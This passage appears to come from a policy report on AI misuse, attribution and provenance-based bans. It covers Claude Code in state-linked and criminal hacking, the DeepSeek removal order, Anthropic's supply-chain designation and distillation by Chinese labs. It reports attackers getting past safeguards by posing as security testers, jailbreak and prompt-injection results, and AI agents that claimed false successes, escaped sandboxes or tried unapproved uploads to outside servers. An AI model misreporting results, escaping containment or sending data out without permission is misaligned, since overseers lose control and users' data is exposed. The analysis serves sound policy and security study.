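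Claude also made mistakes that hindered the hackers. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The company blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). But the published report contains no evidence for that attribution, names no victims and gives no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained about the missing indicators, which other organisations need to search their own networks for the same attackers.

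Anthropic described the operation as well-resourced and professionally coordinated. It also reported signs that the hackers had passed their access on to other teams for longer-term spying, behavior more typical of an intelligence service than of a lone criminal. But the hackers used mostly open-source tools, so there was little custom malware to compare with that of known groups. By September 2026, Anthropic no longer trusted an attack's sophistication as a guide to who was responsible.

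Readers in November 2025 could not check the attribution for themselves, though it may still be correct. Anthropic may well have had account or network records that it shared only with the authorities, and publishing them could have exposed victims or shown the hackers how they had been caught.

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic changed its wording and called GTG-1002 a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may not mean it had become less confident in the attribution, because it used the same cautious label for state groups in general. It also published indicators of compromise for several newer cases, including GTG-20006, which answers part of the complaint. The National (2026) quotes an unconvinced user on X who wrote, "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified".

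Official denials also do little to settle whether an accusation is true, since a government could be expected to issue one either way. *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that when US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation (training their models on the outputs of American ones), Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called the charges groundless and stigmatising.

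### A criminal with the same tool

Three months before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The victims included healthcare organisations and emergency services. The two cases are fairly close to a matched comparison because they involved the same developer, product and basic technique.

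| | Data extortion, August 2025 | GTG-1002, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who acted | A criminal | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state |
| Product | Claude Code | Claude Code |
| Purpose | Ransom | Intelligence |
| Human role | Directed the attacks throughout | Chose targets and approved major steps |
| Scale | At least 17 organisations | About 30 targets, a handful of successful intrusions |
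| Who led the public response | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Hearing in Congress | None known | One, shared with quantum and cloud computing |

If the state connection had a large effect, GTG-1002 should have drawn a much stronger response than the extortion case. It did lead to a minor hearing, but no security agency publicly took charge of either case. After GTG-1002, Anthropic recommended more sharing of threat information, better detection and stronger safeguards. None of these recommendations was aimed at China, and all of them would have made equal sense after the extortion case.

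Anthropic presented GTG-1002 as the first large cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention, while people had directed the extortion throughout. This weakens the comparison, because the hearing may have been a reaction to that novelty and not to China.

Press coverage of the September 2026 report avoids some of these problems, because journalists learned about criminals and suspected state hackers from the same document on the same day. Anthropic had caught suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to leak it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and got into an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. The suspected state hackers, GTG-20006, took hundreds of gigabytes, including more than 300,000 national identity records from a North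 African government authority. The criminals probably exposed more ordinary people.

CNA nevertheless put "Russian, Chinese AI campaigns" in its headline. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) led with Russian spies and Chinese corporations. Both articles mentioned ShinyHunters only after the state-linked hackers, the Chinese firms and the weapons cases. They share so much material that they probably rely on the same news agency story, so they should count as one piece of evidence. By contrast, Mint's *AI for bioweapons?* (2026) put biological weapons first, and CyberScoop (2026), a trade publication, opened with the shrinking skill gap between state hackers and lone criminals.

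Misuse of AI by foreign states seems to attract headlines, at least in general news. But a headline takes very little effort, and the GTG-1002 case suggests that headlines often lead to no further action.

### When neither great power is involved

On 11 November 2026 CloudSek, a cybersecurity company in Singapore, reported that hackers tied to Kazakhstan had used AI agents to steal more than 2,000 national-security documents from Tajikistan. CloudSek said it caught the hackers because they had left a server exposed to the internet (Satter, *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI to steal Tajik government documents, researchers say*, Reuters). The hackers instructed Hermes, an open-source framework for running AI agents, which planned the attacks, carried them out and wrote reports. It searched for targets from about mid-August and broke into the Tajik government's electronic document system a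 couple of weeks later. It then wrote a program to download the files and split them into pieces that were easier to steal.

CloudSek published more of its reasoning than Anthropic did for GTG-1002. It found that the hackers spoke Russian, worked Kazakh business hours and often reached the server through a home internet connection in Kazakhstan. It placed them in a group called Silent Lynx, which other researchers had already tied to Kazakhstan. The language is weak evidence because Russian is common across the region, and someone could fake the working hours. The home connection is stronger evidence of where the hackers were, but it doesn't identify who they worked for.

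Researchers can also look at whom a group avoids attacking. Cisco Talos, a security research team, used this method on YoroTrooper, another group it linked to Kazakhstan, and found only one target inside the country. Nothing shows that YoroTrooper and Silent Lynx are the same people.

The theft from Tajikistan had most of the features that might be expected to cause alarm: Kazakhstan's apparent involvement, secret government documents and an AI that did much of the hacking. Neither government immediately replied to Reuters. The report focused on what the case showed about hackers handing their work over to AI. It did not include the argument that follows Chinese cases, that the United States must beat a competitor in AI, because Kazakhstan is not a plausible competitor.

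A government that says nothing on the day of publication may still care, and may have good reason to keep quiet. The Times of Central Asia reports that Kazakhstan avoids openly accusing Russia of spying for fear of provoking Moscow's propaganda machine. The Record's *Kazakhstan to audit foreign ministry after suspected Russia-linked cyberattack* says the country announced the audit after researchers suspected Russian-backed hackers of a major attack on the ministry. AI was not involved in that case, but it shows how an apparent attack by a foreign state can end up as a domestic security check when the victim has little to gain from a public quarrel with a much stronger neighbour.

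The way security companies report their findings can also let such governments avoid making an accusation. The Times of Central Asia reports that Bitdefender, a security company, linked another spying campaign in the region to Chinese cyberespionage with medium confidence. Bitdefender did not identify a specific group or claim that the Chinese government was involved. A target of that campaign could therefore acknowledge the espionage without confronting Beijing.

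In Mali, the state was probably using AI to monitor its own population. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic found that a consultant in Bamako had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believed he was connected to Mali's national security agency. The system let officials see certain phone records without the required court warrant. Banning his account did not stop the system, because the finished version ran on local models. This is serious state misuse, but its main victims were Malians, and it is much better described as a human rights issue than a national-security one.

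### What a company gains and loses by naming a state

Developers have an interest in how readers understand these cases. The GTG-1002 case began when hackers got past Anthropic's safeguards, partly by pretending to be security testers. That failure looks more forgivable if the hackers worked for a foreign intelligence service than if they were ordinary criminals, and catching them makes the company look vigilant. Anthropic also used the case to argue that it should keep releasing such models, because defenders need the same abilities and its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the attack.

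Naming China can also support policies that a company wants for other reasons, such as tighter export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic has long favoured those controls, though it did not ask for them in its report on GTG-1002.

In June 2026, OpenAI reported that it had found Chinese accounts posting that AI data centres raised Americans' electricity bills. It also connected other accounts to false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI had a more direct stake in this report because it builds data centres and was itself a target of the campaign. It called AI infrastructure a foundation of American technological leadership and described the posts as an attempt to manipulate a legitimate debate.

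OpenAI reported that most of the posts got little or no response. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) also described the campaigns as apparently ineffective, and the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) said the operation had "achieved basically nothing". Yet John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, responded publicly, saying that Americans had legitimate questions about data centres but that the party was exploiting American openness to divide them (Madhyamam, 2026).

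Moolenaar carefully distinguished the residents from the propagandists. Other politicians may not, and people who object to a data centre near their homes could be accused of repeating Chinese talking points. RAND's players also had trouble telling protest from foreign influence. The harmless posts fitted an existing political argument about China and AI infrastructure, which may explain why a senior congressman commented on them.

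Critics can also question a report's timing. Mint points out that Anthropic published its September 2026 findings while preparing to sell shares to the public, two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns. The timing is weak evidence of a motive, because the report covered eight months of investigations and publicity about criminals and spies using a product could worry investors as easily as impress them.

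The companies' reports cover many culprits besides rival states, which suggests that blaming those states is not their only purpose. Anthropic's reports include extortionists, commercial spyware vendors and a French-speaking activist. Anthropic also warned that it had published its most notable cases, not typical ones, so the number of Russian and Chinese cases is not a measure of how much misuse comes from those countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) acknowledges that much of the activity the company investigates, such as translating text or modifying code, lies in a grey zone and could be innocent.

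A company that discloses misuse of its AI has to admit that its product helped someone commit a crime or spy on a government, and it shows future attackers something about how it catches them. It also gives critics good material for arguing that the product should not be on sale. But a developer may be the only organisation that can see a hacker planning attacks on 30 victims at once. If companies stopped publishing, they might still tell victims privately, but other developers and the public would learn much less about how people misuse AI.

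A company can reduce the conflict of interest without publishing everything it knows. It can say separately how confident it is about a user's location, employer and orders, and release indicators that victims can check. It can also let outsiders examine the private evidence, much as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. Analysts with the same access to Anthropic's records on GTG-1002 could have told the public how strong the case against China was without naming the victims.

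## Models and software made in a rival country

The cases in the developers' threat reports all began with an action, such as opening an account or breaking into a server. Governments also treat some products as threats before anyone has misused them, because of who made them and where. In the hospital example, the guess was that politicians would demand the removal of a rival country's models after one had failed. In 2026 the US government ordered one such model removed from its own systems without waiting for a failure of that kind.

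Officials who worry about where a product was made usually start with the law that binds its supplier. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so a Chinese company may have to hand over data even if its managers object. A supplier might also keep hidden access to its product, through a flaw it left in on purpose or an update it can send later. Data can reach China without hidden access, since a chatbot that runs on servers there sends them every question. A government that depends on a rival's product may also lose it in a crisis if the rival withdraws it. Inspectors can use ordinary network tools to see where data goes, but they cannot determine what a foreign government will demand of a company next year.

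### Kaspersky, Huawei and TikTok

Kaspersky is a Russian maker of antivirus software, which needs deep access to a computer to work. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) issued a binding operational directive ordering federal civilian agencies to remove the company's products from their systems. DHS feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's access with or without Kaspersky's help. Kaspersky denied helping any government to spy.

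In 2018 Congress passed a statute that led to a rule against federal purchases of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker. The rule protects the government's own networks. The Commerce Department went further in 2019 and put Huawei on its Entity List, which stops American companies from exporting to a listed firm without a licence. The listing is meant to hurt the firm, or at least to limit its access to technology.

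TikTok's case produced the fullest legal reasoning. In April 2024 Congress passed a law that would bar the video app from American app stores unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, in *TikTok v. Garland*. The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. They found such an interest in keeping China from getting the data TikTok collected on some 170 million American users, which Chinese law could oblige ByteDance to surrender. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, but the justices did not need that argument to uphold the law. They did not require proof that China had already taken the data. The government's prediction that it might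 do so only had to be a reasonable inference from substantial evidence.

The ruling allowed the government to act on a possible threat, but Trump put off enforcing the law several times while he looked for a buyer.

### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company owned by a hedge fund, met the same suspicion within days of becoming famous. In late January 2025, its app became the most downloaded in the United States while the company was unsettling investors in American AI. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) compares the reaction with the worries behind the Huawei rule. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access on 28 January, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department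 barred it from government devices. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked the service on their computers in February 2025. These agencies all acted even though, as far as anyone knew, DeepSeek had not harmed any of them.

A general ban for civilian agencies took another 18 months. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 on 24 July 2026, and DHS published it on 20 October.

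He used the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which grew out of the Kaspersky directive. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* explains the procedure. An inter-agency council studies a supplier and may recommend that agencies stop buying its products (exclusion) or take out those they already have (removal). The supplier gets 30 days to respond. The homeland security secretary then decides for civilian agencies, the defence secretary for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each can adopt, change or refuse the recommendation. The recommendation stays secret, but the orders are public, and the supplier can challenge them in the federal appeals court in Washington. The Federal Acquisition Security Council (2021) made the procedure a formal rule, yet no official issued an order until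 September 2025, when American intelligence agencies had to drop Acronis, a Swiss company. Officials can evidently use the act against suppliers outside rival countries.

Mullin's order requires civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products out of every purchasing channel. Agencies must also remove those products from their systems, along with other companies' tools "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek. The Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence issued separate orders for military and intelligence systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) describes these orders as narrower in scope and notes that they give no reasons.

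An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing to the cybersecurity agency CISA, explain why an essential task or the national interest requires it, and outline other ways to reduce the risk. The secretary will review the order every year, and exception requests were due within 60 days of its issuance (ExecutiveGov, 2026). That deadline fell around 22 September, four weeks before the order became public. Agencies presumably received it in July, but a contractor may have learned of it only in October. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must now check their own and their subcontractors' federal work for DeepSeek products and report any they find within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026).

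DHS gave several reasons, according to NDTV Profit, IBTimes UK and MeriTalk. The table separates the evidence officials can cite from what they fear. Its last column is an interpretation.

| Ground | What officials can point to | What remains a possibility | Would it fit an American model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese servers under Chinese law | Where the servers are, and the state's legal powers | A demand for the data | No |
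| Personal data from user accounts | DeepSeek collects it at sign-up | Tracking of users, and use by Chinese intelligence | The collection would |
| Prompts typed by officials | Prompts travel to DeepSeek's servers | Sensitive material reaching the Chinese state | Only in part, since an American firm would receive them |
| Flaws in the iPhone app | Researchers found critical vulnerabilities | Someone exploiting them | Yes, if its app had similar flaws |
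| Malware or flaws inside the models | Evidence about the app, which is a different product | The whole ground | Yes |
| Inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Language models in general produce them | Damage to government work | Yes |

These grounds do not include a known case of Chinese officials getting American government data through DeepSeek. That doesn't make the order unreasonable, because successful spying leaves little public evidence, and the Supreme Court accepted a similar prediction about TikTok. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* also notes that some of the privacy concerns could apply to American models. The concern about the Chinese state's power over DeepSeek could not, and that power is the main reason most of the other concerns look serious.

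The grounds fit DeepSeek's own app much better than the order's full scope. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so an agency or contractor can download one and run it on American servers without sending prompts to China. The order still requires agencies to remove tools built this way. The argument about Chinese servers and user accounts does not apply to those tools, so the case for removing them depends largely on hidden flaws in the model, for which DHS seems to have the least evidence.

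In autumn 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards institute NIST, published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with several American ones. The DeepSeek models had security weaknesses that would matter even if an agency ran them on its own server. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the test, were on average 12 times more likely than agents on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get past a model's safeguards), R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

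But these results show poor defences, which any careless developer's models could have, and are only weak evidence of control from Beijing. The result most closely tied to the models' origin was that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American ones. The findings suggest that agencies had good reason to avoid these particular models, and that a minimum security standard would have excluded them without mentioning China. The center tested models from 2025, so later ones might do better.

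### The blacklisting that Washington put off

About five weeks before Mullin signed the order, the administration reportedly delayed blacklisting the same company and more than 100 other Chinese firms. Newsquawk's *US delays blacklisting China's DeepSeek and over 100 Chinese firms* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Washington was holding off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, although officials had judged the firms to be national-security risks. A blog post, Awesome Capital's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), identifies the blacklist as the Entity List. Unnamed sources are weak evidence of motive, but such restraint would fit with Trump's later summit with Xi Jinping.

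If the reports are right, this is close to a matched comparison, because the company, its country of origin, the government and the summer are the same and only the measure differs. Removing DeepSeek from federal computers does China little harm. Blacklisting more than 100 Chinese firms at once would have been a serious act of economic conflict, and Beijing could have retaliated. Officials could have held the same view of DeepSeek throughout and acted only where they expected minor consequences.

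A similar calculation may have delayed the order's publication. The order did not appear in the Federal Register for almost three months, during which Trump and Xi met and their governments agreed to talk about AI. Ordinary bureaucratic delay would explain the gap just as well.

Washington's restraint was also selective, and officials don't need an incident to restrict a Chinese product. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* lists the order alongside bans on importing new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, and a July vote on security grounds against devices that contain key hardware from Chinese companies. The communications regulator was also due to vote on barring Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market, though they had tested 82 percent of US electronics in 2025.

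### A Qwen model and a server in Beijing

An incident occurred three days after DHS published its order. On Friday 23 October, the Canadian AI company Cohere was running a routine cybersecurity test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model made by the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to Cohere's account, as described in The Vanguard USA (2026), the model was asked to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. It then inventoried the machine it was running on and tried to upload a small test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route to the internet. Cohere does not claim that any data escaped.

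Cohere published its account on Monday 26 October. According to CNA, the company estimated that this behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 actions across the tests. At that rate, Cohere calculated, a busy service whose agents take 10 million actions a week might produce up to 100 attempts a week. An attempt would succeed only on a machine with an open connection. The file in the original case held placeholder text, and an attempt to send a customer's documents would be far more alarming.

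The case attracted attention because businesses choose open-weight models partly to keep their data in-house. Running a model on a company's own server does not guarantee privacy if the model can issue network commands. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, more than any other country's.

Cohere said the model might contain a deliberate mechanism for calling home, or it might be repeating something left over from its training. Developers train agents in thousands of simulated workplaces and reward them for finishing tasks. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* explains that if those simulations routinely stored files on Alibaba's cloud, the model could learn to save files there by default. Cohere said nobody outside the laboratory that trained the model could tell which was right.

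Critics objected to Cohere's follow-up test, in which researchers typed the beginning of a network command and let the model complete it. Some of the addresses it filled in belonged to Alibaba servers in China. The test shows that the model readily produces these addresses when given a partial command, but not how often it would contact them unprompted. Cohere replied that the first upload attempt had happened without such prompting. It then released the raw records of its tests and a script for reproducing the behaviour. The Indian Express reports that one researcher who analysed the records found that Qwen could invent suspicious web addresses, but saw no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor to extract users' data.

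The training explanation seems more likely. A spy would have little use for a placeholder file, and sending it to an address that openly belongs to the model's maker is a poor way to hide. The rarity of the upload attempts is weak evidence either way, because a backdoor that waits for a particular trigger would also show up rarely in tests. Researchers could learn more by placing fake secrets on some test machines and checking whether upload attempts become more common there. They could also run the same tests on American models and count how often those models try to reach their own makers' cloud servers. Without that baseline, nobody knows whether a rate of one in 100,000 is unusual. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company had seen its own models get "really creative" about escaping their sandboxes.

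Cohere stands to gain from the story because it sells "sovereign AI" to businesses and governments and competes with free models such as Qwen. Zhang said he wasn't asking for full regulation of open-weight models, but Cohere called on governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models that run on government computers. Releasing the records counts in Cohere's favour because outsiders could check its claims. Alibaba was not immediately available when Reuters asked for comment, and neither Cohere's post nor the first report, by TechCrunch, included a reply from Alibaba.

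The case's official category also depends on the cause, which is still unresolved. Under the October guidance from NIST and the security agencies, behavior left over from training could make this a control incident or a near miss, because nobody directed the model to contact Beijing. A deliberate mechanism would count as adversarial direction, which that category excludes. Officials would need Alibaba's training records to decide, and Alibaba has every reason to say the cause was innocent even if it was not.

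Within four weeks, US senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, had cited the blocked upload of placeholder text in an 18 November letter to Jay Clayton, who leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force. They warned that AI-enabled cyber threats were growing faster than the country's defences. Their other examples of threats to national infrastructure included flaws AI had discovered in the programming language PHP, rogue AI that disrupted banking services, and data breaches at Japanese companies.

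### The same kind of escape by an American model

The OpenAI agent that queried a chatbot in September, a month before the Qwen test, had also made an unapproved outside connection.

| | OpenAI agent, September 2026 | Qwen model, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model was made | United States | China |
| Did it connect? | Yes | No, the sandbox blocked it |
| Destination | An outside chatbot | A server of the model's maker, in Beijing |
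| Who disclosed it | The developer | A competitor |
| Where the model was running | Inside OpenAI | On a machine run by Cohere, as anyone could |
| Main suspicion | Failed containment | Espionage, then a leftover from training |
| What followed | OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work | Release of test records, calls for clearer rules, the senators' letter |

The American incident was worse if judged by the connection alone, because the agent got out. But where the technology came from changed the questions people asked. After OpenAI's disclosure, people discussed why the restrictions had failed and when training could safely resume. After Cohere's disclosure, they asked whether a foreign company had built a way to steal data. The suspicion was reasonable given Alibaba's legal position in China, but the available evidence for it was weak.

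Other differences could have produced some of the same effect. The Qwen model tried to reach its maker, which would have looked suspicious in any country. It was also already available for anyone to download, and a competitor had broken the news. An American open-weight model that tried to upload a file to its developer's cloud would be a much better comparison. People would probably ask about data theft in that case too, though perhaps without bringing an intelligence service into it.

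In the proposals that the press reported, the senators asked for faster development of defensive AI tools and strong security standards for autonomous agents. Neither was aimed specifically at China, and both would apply equally to OpenAI. The model's Chinese origin probably helped get the case onto the senators' list, but the remedy they proposed was closer to one for a shared hazard.

### An American company under the same law

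The case of Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, is the strongest evidence that officials can treat a supplier that has no foreign connection as a security threat. The case began as a disagreement over a contract and involved no AI accident or attack.

Anthropic's terms for military customers prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he might label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel its help as a firm essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth made a formal determination against the company under two statutes, one of them the 2018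 act later used against DeepSeek.

The reasons came largely from a memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who now helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he cited the refusal, Anthropic's ability to alter its models, and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Michael feared that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested the episode had been a misunderstanding.

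Two courts then reached opposite results. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, found the designation under the older defence statute unlawful. The government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI, which left only its statement that it could not trust the company. The judge concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She also found their behaviour hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, because the department had kept negotiating with the company after designating it. The department had earlier granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

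On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. The majority read the act as covering any person who might manipulate a product so that it fails to perform, whatever the motive, and accepted that Anthropic's intentions were probably noble. Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training and that the military can't use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product.

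On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case, because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the exclusion stands for Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar the company from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The exclusion's reach within the Pentagon is uncertain, because as of October officials had not posted the formal order needed to apply it broadly (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*,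 2026).

With both companies, the government worried about who would control the product after delivery. Officials feared what the Chinese state could make DeepSeek do and what Anthropic might decide to do on its own. The responses were also similar. In each case a security agency took the lead, and the government used a supply-chain statute and demanded that the product be removed. Anthropic's designation shows that a product's origin is not the only thing that can trigger this treatment.

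Anthropic's American origin did help it fight back. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from 149 former judges, retired military officers, industry groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. DeepSeek also has a right of appeal under the act, but retired American officers would be unlikely to support it.

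### Whether origin makes a good rule

The best argument for rules based on provenance is that nobody can yet inspect an AI model thoroughly enough to do without them. Cohere had the Qwen model's weights and written reasoning, and could repeat its tests as often as it liked, but it still couldn't say whether the behaviour was deliberate. A supplier's legal obligations are much easier to establish. At least for a government buyer with several suppliers to choose from, excluding a safe model is also a less serious mistake than admitting a compromised one. The first loses the buyer some money and convenience, while the second may leak secrets for years without the buyer finding out. Because successful espionage is designed to leave no evidence, it makes little sense to wait for proof of harm.

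However, a model's country of origin is a poor guide to what it will do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and filed incomplete visa applications were American, so a ban on Chinese models would have prevented neither incident. The DeepSeek order is also inconsistent. CyberScoop points out that it names only one Chinese developer, although Moonshot and Alibaba have prompted similar concerns. An agency could comply by replacing DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, even though Alibaba is subject to the same Chinese laws. Open weights make enforcement harder, because another company can adapt a Chinese model and sell it under a new name.

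A European or Indian ministry that followed the reasoning of the DeepSeek order might reasonably hesitate to use an American model. American courts and agencies can compel American companies to hand over data, and Washington has threatened an AI developer with compulsion over how the military uses its product. Demand for Cohere's "sovereign AI" depends partly on customers' doubts about American models.

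National origin seems a good reason to keep a rival's hosted services and automatic updates out of government, because the supplier can still see the data or change the product. It is a much weaker reason to ban a fixed copy of a model on an isolated network, where the buyer can block outside connections, as Cohere did, and test for the kinds of weaknesses that NIST measured. These steps would not rule out a hidden trigger that makes the model write subtly bad code, so an intelligence agency might still refuse to take the risk. The risk is much lower for a city library using the same copy to sort its catalogue.

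## Theft of AI secrets and distillation by foreign firms

When officials removed DeepSeek from federal computers, they feared that American data would leak to China through a Chinese product. They also accuse DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of taking abilities directly from American models. Such incidents kill nobody, take down no systems, and usually leave the victim with everything it had before. Even so, three American security agencies publicly named six Chinese companies over them, which is more than any of the agencies is known to have done after GTG-1002.

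### What a rival can take

Anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, has the whole model and can run it without the developer's monitoring. Stolen source code and training methods would help a rival build better models of its own, though it would still need chips and data. Stolen chip designs would help it make hardware that it can't buy. Stealing any of these normally requires an insider or a break-in.

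Distillation requires neither, because the company only has to use the model. It works roughly as follows:

1. The company sends a strong model (the teacher) a huge number of questions about one ability, such as repairing software.
2. It stores the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out step by step.
3. It trains its own weaker model (the student) on them, adjusting the student's weights so that it gives a higher probability to each successive word of the teacher's answer.
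4. It may also ask the teacher to grade the student's own attempts, then use the grades as rewards in further training.

A developer distilling its own model can train the new model on the words the original chose and on the probabilities it gave to every other possible word, which contain much more information. An outsider usually sees only the text, and learns only about the abilities its prompts cover. Distillation by an outsider therefore produces a partial imitation, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the complete model.

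Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, since developers routinely distil their large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. The dispute is about competitors who distil a developer's models without permission. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory has to disguise itself to query the model.

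### From a company's complaint to a security advisory

Suspicion of distillation by foreign firms goes back to DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025, when its R1 model seemed to rival OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about $6 million. David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, claimed at the time that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation from OpenAI, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Microsoft researchers had already noticed people apparently connected to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024.

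On 12 February 2026, OpenAI formally accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, in a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically, and had sent requests through third parties to get around its restrictions.

Eleven days later, Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

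| | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | Over 150,000 | Over 3.4 million | Over 13 million |
| Abilities sought | Reasoning, grading, and safe answers to politically sensitive questions | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding, computer vision | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Link to the company | Request data traced to particular researchers | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

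The laboratories reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' questions with those of unrelated customers.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation. He promised to share intelligence with American developers, work with them on defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) calls this the first major American response to the companies' complaints. The next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments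 and sent Beijing a formal message. PC Gamer reported that China's embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander".

In July Kratsios accused one company, Moonshot, of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed which versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each had used. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports the agencies' estimate that the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024. The agencies described these breaches of terms of use in the language of cyberattacks, classifying the companies' methods with MITRE ATLAS,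 a catalogue of techniques that adversaries use against AI systems.

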